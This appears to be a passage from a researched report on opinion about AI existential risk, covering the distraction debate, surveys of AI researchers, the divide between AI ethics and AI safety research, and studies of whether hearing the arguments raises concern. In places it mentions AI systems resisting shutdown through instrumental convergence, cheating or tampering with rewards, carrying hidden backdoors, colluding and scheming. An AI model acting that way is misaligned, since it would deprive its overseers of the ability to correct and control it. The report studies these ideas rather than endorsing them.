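Many critics of extinction talk object to its effects as much as to its accuracy. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher on technology and inequality, and Emily Bender, a linguist, argue that the real threats are wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They say AI companies publish research that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and that the companies gain from this distraction. Bender remained more concerned about immediate risks in January 2026, according to UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

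A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that governments will race each other to have AI if they believe it will be all-powerful. The race, it says, attracts investment and makes regulation look like a handicap, which suits the technology companies. The editorial also objects that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion to the exclusion of others.

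Some arguments for putting present-day harms first are about attention or money. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes a contrast effect, in which misinformation and lost privacy look "inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records a complaint from the AI ethics side of a split research community that the focus on existential risk draws away funding, talent and government attention. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that forecasts become less useful for planning the further ahead they go, so time is better spent on problems that people can already see.

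The version someone holds matters because evidence against one may not count against the others. An experiment on readers can look for the contrast effect, because it happens in a reader's mind. But the race Nature describes is between governments, and it could be real even if the public cared as much about bias as before.

*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* reconstructs the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The argument starts from the premise that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. A further premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the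 dispute is over whether they are true.

The philosophers accept that money for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the growth better. They argue that the product attracted investors, and the faster development then alarmed people about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. They also point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. These are fair replies, but they mostly show that the critics haven't proved their case, not that no distraction occurs. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

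Price and Connelly (2023) give a different reply in *Nature and the Machines*. They accept that attention is limited and don't deny that talk of extinction might draw it away from other things, but they argue that this would be justified if the risk is serious enough. They accuse the journal *Nature* of ignoring the consequences of being wrong. If it persuades governments to drop the subject and the danger turns out to be real, the loss could be total. However, the two sides already disagreed about whether the risk is that serious.

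Others think the two worries support each other. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, Jan Brauner (not the Brauner of the German survey) and Alan Chan (2023) argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. A rule requiring companies to test models before release and report what goes wrong would catch some discriminatory models and some dangerous ones. If Kasirzadeh is right about accumulation, reducing manipulation today would also reduce existential risk. Campaigners have a tactical version of the same idea, and Trippenbach and colleagues favour messages that begin with present harms.

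Reading that AI might wipe out humanity may make people more concerned about its present harms. They may come away thinking that AI is powerful and badly supervised, and then find it easier to believe that it also spreads lies and takes jobs. The distraction hypothesis predicts instead that concern about present harms will fall after such reading.

### Three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three studies on 10,800 different people, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

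Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, but they had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the answers.

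Participants in the first study then rated AI's capability, meaning how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three measures.

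The table gives the change in ratings among people who read the existential headlines. The figures in brackets are p-values, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance, so the p-values are corrected for the number of tests.

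| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1–10) | | | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
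| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it. Six of the seven results in the four lower rows are positive, whereas they would be negative if the headlines had also distracted people from present-day harms.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate harms in Hoes and Gilardi's Study 2. The contrast effect predicts this, since a lost job may look smaller beside the end of the world. The result easily passed the usual significance threshold before correction and narrowly missed it afterward, with a p-value of 0.051, which is almost as strong as evidence just under the threshold. On its own, Study 2 would give the distraction hypothesis some support on one measure, though the same participants rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, which points the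 other way.

The fall of 0.42 did not recur in Study 3. Based on the published p-value, the margin of error around Study 3's +0.11 runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of that size is well outside it. The same calculation for likelihood and capability gives a similar answer. If headlines about extinction make Americans care less about present harms, they probably lower any of the ten-point ratings by less than a fifth of a point.

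However, half the participants in Study 2 were British, while all those in Study 3 were American, so Study 3 couldn't have detected an effect confined to Britain. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, while those in Study 3 rated them all. Chance is still the simplest explanation for the fall, but it would be worth testing another British sample.

The psychological version of the reinforcement view has a little support. In Study 1, the existential headlines raised the rating for immediate harm by 0.18, nearly two thirds as much as they raised the rating for existential harm. In Study 3, the rise was smaller and was not statistically significant after the correction. It also appeared on the measure that Hoes and Gilardi trusted least. The control group read nothing, so some of the rise may come from reading anything about AI's power.

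A more basic problem is that rating scales don't force participants to choose. A participant can rate both extinction and bias a 9, but the distraction hypothesis is about limited attention and time, as when a reader finishes only one story or a legislature has time for only one bill. Hoes and Gilardi did have some participants rank the outcomes, which forces a choice, but their published test of the hypothesis relies on the separate ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, and the experiments support that careful wording. They are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make readers dismiss bias, but they can't settle what happens when people have to choose.

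### Newsrooms, legislatures and foundations

The experiments measured opinions right after people spent a minute or two reading five headlines. They don't show the effects of following news about rogue AI for three years, which might make someone numb or lead them to stop reading about anything else. The experiments also took place in the first half of 2024, long before the warnings about rogue AI agents that preceded Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll. Extinction headlines may affect readers differently if they have seen such warnings in the ordinary news.

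*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), an analysis of news coverage in 27 countries, found that existential risks made up a small but not negligible part of the reporting. Most coverage dealt with risks that were already showing up in society. This weakens the claim that doomsday has taken over the news, but the analysis covered only English-language reporting, and counting stories doesn't measure their prominence. One front-page story about extinction may influence readers more than twenty short items about biased software. The analysis also found surprisingly little coverage of AI's cognitive risks and harmful content, so some present-day harms do get little attention, but stories about extinction seem too rare to be the cause.

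The evidence on lawmakers is limited to individual cases. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job loss alongside the most dangerous capabilities. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted a few days later fits the distraction hypothesis better. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers defended this focus by saying that other national and international bodies were already working on present-day harms. Neither case shows what the officials would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

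The funding evidence is also hard to interpret. The Ford Foundation gave Hanna's employer, the Distributed AI Research Institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, so its yearly support rose after extinction became front-page news. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work centred on present-day harms. But interest in every aspect of AI was growing at the time. Alarm about extinction might have increased these grants, or reduced them by competing for funding.

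At least one prominent person who held the distraction hypothesis has given it up. After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought events had not supported the hypothesis for either individual opinion or the coalitions that lobby for laws. His evidence about the coalitions was that the safety and ethics camps had repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts, starting with the Biden order, even though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

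## What AI researchers believe, and how ethics and safety became separate fields

Even people who know how AI works disagree about how dangerous it is. In one survey, half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly bad outcome, at 5 percent or more. In another, only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry. Researchers who specialise in AI's dangers have also split into the two camps Narayanan described, ethics and safety, which seldom write papers together.

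### A median of 5 percent and a mean of 16

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them took its survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, the group asked how likely respondents thought it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent.

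The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers, and the mean depends heavily on such answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent, their median would be 5 percent and their mean 16.3 percent. The two highest answers make up almost three quarters of the total. If the highest fell from 80 to 40, the mean would drop to 12.3 percent, but the median would stay at 5 because it depends only on the middle answers.

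Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
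| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The third row should not be higher than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The gap between the means is larger than chance would normally produce. It looks like the conjunction fallacy that YouGov saw in Americans' answers about nuclear weapons, and researchers seem to have committed it despite their technical training.

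The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When AI Impacts asked what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent said slower, 38 percent said faster and 27 percent said the current pace.

These answers are three years old. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote in October 2025, still described the results as "coming soon". In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. These figures can't show a rise or fall from the earlier 5 percent, because the death of a tenth of humanity is a less extreme outcome than extinction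 and each forecast assumes a particular pace of progress. But they give no sign that experts have stopped taking the danger seriously.

### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London (UCL) ran in June and July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses. Of these respondents, 3,718 described their worries in their own words. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk was at 3.4 percent.

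The same person could honestly answer 5 percent to AI Impacts and leave extinction out of her answer to UCL. Suppose a speech-recognition researcher has no theory of how AI might destroy humanity but can't rule it out, so she answers 5 percent. The following summer, UCL asks for the one thing that worries her most. Her views haven't changed, but she writes "voice cloning" because criminals are already using a method from her own field, while extinction seems remote and she doesn't know what she could do about it.

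AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of extinction, so anyone who thought it possible had to give a number above zero. UCL's question didn't mention any danger. To name extinction, researchers had to think of it themselves, as in Rethink Priorities' survey with the blank spaces, and worry about it more than anything else. Even if every researcher put the odds of extinction at 5 percent, none of those UCL surveyed might have named it.

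A 5 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million deaths on average, so anyone who ranked dangers by multiplying likelihood by damage would put extinction far ahead of fake news. If UCL's respondents hold odds like those in the earlier survey, the 3 percent figure means that very few of them rank dangers this way. They may not mean the 5 percent as literally as an engineer means a failure rate, or they may, like other people, worry most about immediate harms. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also took everyday harms seriously, with 86 percent saying the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of eleven scenarios.

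The 3 percent figure also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They had separate ones for alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0), although the AI Impacts question explicitly includes severe disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives 12 percent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two of the categories. That would be about as large as the biggest single category. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about control or alignment. So 3 percent is a fair count of the people who wrote about extinction, but it is too low for those whose main worry is that advanced AI will escape human control.

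O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. This is hard to accept for the whole group, because in their own data 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most tasks, is inevitable, and only 24 percent disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't.

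### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully before giving a number.

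The complaint about the assumption applies to the question in the last row of the table above. The three extinction questions don't contain the assumption, and their mean answers were higher. This may be because the broader question in the last row made people divide 100 percent among several good and bad outcomes, which leaves less room for a high number. But respondents reached the extinction questions at the end of the survey, after imagining such machines, so the assumption could still have influenced their answers.

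Grace told the magazine that it matters whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Her later reply deals with who took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. More importantly, respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5 percent median as everyone else, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce that figure. Enthusiasts can raise an estimate, though. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent on nearly the same question among people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard.

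The same finding also supports Dietterich's doubt that the answers came from careful analysis. If people who can't remember thinking about a subject say 5 percent, then 5 percent may be what people say when they have no view. In a study that AI Impacts discusses, researchers showed college graduates the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, before having them give the odds of extinction in the form "1 in X". The odds they gave were almost a million times lower than without these prompts. Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1 percent, and that those who had thought hard about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The second point fits Field's finding that the least concerned experts knew least about AI safety. The survey is good evidence that a typical researcher does not rule out a catastrophe, but poor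 evidence that the chance is 5 percent, and Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates.

Low response rates weaken both surveys. AI Impacts received answers from 15 percent of the people it contacted. AI Impacts puts UCL's rate at 4 percent, while UCL reports 7.6 percent because it counts everyone who started the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticized AI Impacts for leaving out the two main conferences on AI ethics. Grace's checks cannot correct for the absence of people she never invited.

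### Two fields and few links

AI safety and AI ethics have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety to philosophers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their concerns into technical questions, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward by cheating. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, shaped the field's priorities. AI ethics drew on applied ethics and the social study of technology, and grew through research on systems already in use, such as face analysis software that made more errors on some groups than others.

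Safety and ethics researchers learn to look for different faults in the same system. Suppose a hospital's software refers too few Black patients for extra care. A safety researcher would probably ask whether the designers gave it the wrong objective. An ethics researcher would ask whose records trained it, who chose the objective, and how a patient could challenge the decision. After ten years of such work among colleagues who ask the same questions, each may come to see the faults they study as the main danger of AI.

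Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them using lists of safety and ethics keywords, and had a language model remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They classed authors as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in their papers. Of the pairs who had written together, 83.1 percent were in the same category, more than would be expected by chance.

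They then looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58 percent of these chains. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 percent still lay on 52.9 percent of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few authors write with many others, as in most sciences. The length of the chains is better evidence of separation, though the difference is modest. Only 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs could be connected in five steps or fewer, against 21.5 percent with shuffled labels.

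Half of the authors in the network also counted as mixed, because a few keywords from the other field were enough to qualify. The study doesn't compare ethics and safety with other neighbouring fields. Researchers in computer vision and robotics may write together just as rarely, and those fields aren't usually described as divided.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the topics of 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers, many of them from laboratories' own websites. Racial disparity, facial recognition, the management of workers by algorithm and the lack of any way to appeal a decision appeared almost only in the ethics papers. The safety papers covered catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors in models, collusion between AI systems and tampering with rewards.

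Ethics and safety researchers also both want to explain why an AI system made a decision. Ethics researchers usually want the explanation for the person affected, while safety researchers want it so that they can monitor and control the system. Both groups try to teach AI systems human values, and both complain that benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to.

AI ethics and AI safety papers still rarely discuss each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas, and 95.4 percent scored low on both. They call this disengagement and define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their measure can't show that it was deliberate. Someone writing about image classifiers that fail in fog, for example, has no particular reason to discuss ethics. Only 32 papers rejected the other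 field's framing outright, and 26 of those were ethics papers.

### Does the field shape the belief?

The separation could arise in two ways. Students might enter a field with no strong view and adopt their colleagues' views, or people who already fear extinction might choose safety while people angry about discrimination choose ethics. In the second case, people's choice of field would result from the disagreement rather than cause it.

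Neither study shows which of these is right, because both examined papers rather than beliefs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh explicitly leave the social causes and the role of funding to others. The fields' history suggests that belief came first for the founders, since Bostrom was writing about extinction long before the field existed. That history is weaker evidence about people who joined later, such as a student who joined a safety group in 2024 because it had money and an interesting problem.

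A proper test would ask students about AI risk before they choose a supervisor, and again three years later. If working in a field changes people's beliefs, students who started with the same view but entered different fields should disagree by the second survey. If people instead choose fields that suit their existing beliefs, the difference should be there at the start and hardly grow. Students who ended up in a field by accident, for example because their first-choice supervisor moved away, would be especially useful to study.

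The split between ethics and safety can't account for most of the disagreement among AI researchers, because most of them work in neither field. Safety and ethics made up about 6 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller collected. In the AI Impacts survey, only 10.3 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, yet the answers varied widely. The type of employer doesn't seem to matter much either. Karanam found that about the same share of researchers named existential risk in industry as in universities, which counts a little against the idea that a company salary makes researchers play it down. The split does more to explain why specialists in the two fields keep disagreeing, since people who seldom work together have few chances to change each other's minds.

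### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter to argue that the division between the fields is itself a judgement about people, because the definition of safety determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Leading AI companies publish frameworks naming the dangers that oblige them to act, usually loss of control and help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, so a model that put Black applicants at a disadvantage in housing or employment across a whole country would not trigger the safeguards that a risk of weapons misuse would. The frameworks also influence which tests people build, and those tests influence which research gets funded and published.

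To test this, Silva used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety grew from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics, which made up 6.0 percent. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

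Some of this follows from the definitions. Silva's instructions classified most work on social bias as ethics, and mentioning catastrophic risk did not by itself count as harm to people, so a paper about preventing human extinction could fall outside the 11 percent. Silva concedes that the definitions are a design choice, and so also measures the vocabulary each abstract uses for racial harm, which doesn't depend on them. Of 254 papers focused on race, three described the harm in safety terms. Even papers showing that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English appeared as ethics, although the filters are a safety measure.

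A safety researcher could reply that extinction would kill Black people too, and that putting it first excludes nobody. That answers the charge that safety protects only some people, but it doesn't explain why a nationwide pattern of discrimination should fall below the threshold for action. Under Bostrom's definition, the reason would be that humanity could recover. Whether that reason is good enough is a question of values, and technical expertise gives researchers no special authority on it.

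The figures also complicate the claim that safety has pushed ethics aside. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 a year and their share stayed between 5 and 7 percent, so safety grew without shrinking ethics overall. Few of the safety papers were about catastrophe. Only 28 dealt mainly with scheming AI, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, though safety researchers publish much of their work outside conferences. Most of the rest were about looking inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave.

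## Whether learning the arguments makes people more worried

Explaining the case for AI risk makes people somewhat more worried on average, especially if they are new to it. But the changes are small compared with the differences between people, and also presenting the case against can reverse them. This limits how much can be explained by the knowledge account, which holds that people dismiss the danger because they have never met the arguments for it.

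The account is plausible as a description of one person. Tom, a hypothetical database engineer, hears that AI might kill everyone. He pictures a hateful robot, knows that software doesn't hate anyone, and stops listening. He has never come across instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems will tend to pursue the same few subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Neither a system that runs a warehouse nor one that proves theorems can continue its work once someone turns it off, so both have a reason to resist being turned off, even if they hate nobody. Learning this argument should worry Tom if ignorance of it is what keeps him calm, but it should make little difference if he is calm for some other reason.

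### What 111 experts knew

The best evidence for the account is Field's survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10 percent responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Academics made up 66 percent of the sample, people in industry 16 percent, and safety researchers 9 percent.

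Only 21 percent of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results contradict this.) Fifty-eight percent were as unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. These gaps are less striking given that 43 percent didn't know empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, and 41 percent didn't know Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. AI experts evidently know their own specialties but not much about others.

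Experts who were familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more worried about AI risk. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of the rest. They were also less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers.

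Field groups such beliefs into two worldviews. Experts who see AI as a "controllable tool" trust that it can be switched off, want advanced AI sooner and know less about the safety literature. Those who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and more often work in safety. The evidence is a network that links answers with a correlation of 0.25 or higher. It shows which beliefs tend to go together, but not how many experts hold all the beliefs in either worldview.

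A few safety researchers may also account for much of the link between knowledge and concern. There were no more than about ten of them, and most came from that one fellowship. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They know the vocabulary because their job requires it. Recomputing the correlations without them would show how much of the link remains.

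Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In the sample, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered all these questions, at least 40 percent of the sample barely knew the term "instrumental convergence" and still thought researchers should be concerned.

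The most concerned experts knew slightly less about machine learning itself, so a sceptic could reverse the knowledge account and argue that alarm comes from ignorance of how real systems work. The correlations support both accounts about equally well, which is a reason to be careful with each.

### How worry can come before knowledge

Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers are already concerned about AI risk, and 60 percent of them study instrumental convergence because of that concern. Only 15 percent of the other 900 study it, perhaps because a colleague mentioned it. Nobody changes their mind as a result.

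| | Studied the concept | Did not study it |
|---|---|---|
| Already concerned | 60 | 40 |
| Not concerned | 135 | 765 |
| Share who are concerned | 60 of 195, or 31% | 40 of 805, or 5% |

A survey of these researchers afterwards would find that those familiar with the concept were six times as likely to be concerned. Teaching it to everybody would still not raise concern, although the survey results could easily lead someone to expect a rise to about 31 percent.

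Despite this example, studying the arguments may still persuade some people. If it had persuaded 14 of the 135 unconcerned researchers who looked into the concept, 38 percent of the familiar group would be concerned instead of 31 percent. But a survey taken once could produce the same result if nobody had changed their mind and slightly more of the worried researchers had done the reading. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure people's views before and after they learn something, or randomly assign who learns it.

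In the second half of Field's survey, each expert rated nine statements about AI, read a randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. The four passages were one by Stuart Russell, the textbook writer who signed the 2023 statement; a warning about several technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy; a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the *WIRED* article had much the same effect as the warnings.

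Field suggests that the experts' worldviews are robust and that people may be defensive about them. That could be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 per passage. Comparing two such groups' final answers on whether people overstate the risks would give a margin of error of around 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Comparing how much each person's answer changed would narrow the margin, but the experiment could still miss a modest effect.

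The written comments reveal more about experts who stayed calm. One reader objected that extrapolating from a graph would also predict transistors smaller than physics allows. This reader had read the argument and rejected it, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the rejection.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the same people's views before and after an hour of argument at the Harvard event on 11 March 2026. It was written by Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

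About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

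| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

As the knowledge account predicts, the talk changed the views of the people who knew least and had little effect on those who already knew the arguments. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. The drop among self-described experts comes from two people out of ten, so it could easily be due to chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

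The account fits what people believed when they arrived less well. If familiarity with the arguments makes people worried, the well-read attendees should have started out more worried than the newcomers, but there was no significant relationship between familiarity and worry. After the event there was a significant relationship in the opposite direction, with the people who had known least giving higher estimates.

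Self-selection may explain the missing relationship between knowledge and worry. Someone who follows AI closely might attend such a talk out of professional interest, but someone who knows little about it probably wouldn't spend an evening on a book with that title unless they were already worried. The audience would then include few calm, uninformed people like Tom. Self-selection can hide a link, just as it created one among the 1,000 researchers. The audience was unusual, since 93 percent agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

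The before-and-after design had no control group, so we can't know how many people would have changed their answers after an hour of talk about something else. The attendees had just heard a speaker argue that AI could kill everyone, and some may have felt they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. They also reported their prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might well have decided that they hadn't known much before, which would make newcomers seem more persuadable than they were.

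Soares also had a stake in the result, because he was the speaker, wrote the book and co-wrote the paper. That is a reason for caution about the paper's conclusion that such events shift opinion, although it does report the drop among experts, which does not support his case.

### Arguments with and without replies

Ordinary Americans who read a short argument, rather than attending a talk, barely changed their estimates of AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 people in all, with 500 in the largest. Katja Grace and Nathan Young asked people for the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and then asked again.

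In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimate after reading an argument that AI is dangerous, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as 21 to 7 only about once in 80 tries. Grace thinks estimates fell, even though many of the people who lowered theirs said they found the argument fairly compelling, because the page listed counterarguments under each argument. In later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates went up overall.

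Estimates rose only slightly. In the largest round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, from 24 percent. With 500 people, a gap of that size between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates would occur by chance roughly one time in fifteen.

Someone who learns the whole debate also learns the counterarguments, which complicates the knowledge account because it usually takes "the arguments" to mean arguments for worry. A commenter on the AI Impacts post suggested adding an answer to each counterargument, and wondered whether that would reverse the effect again. If it did, people would be following whichever side they heard from last. The comparison between rounds isn't a proper experiment, though, since Grace and Young didn't randomly assign who saw counterarguments, and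 only 40 people were in the round that included them.

A public debate in Toronto's Munk series is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67 percent of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark at the start. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 points against them by the end. The swing is too small to show that hearing both sides makes people less worried, but it doesn't support the idea that hearing more arguments makes them more worried.

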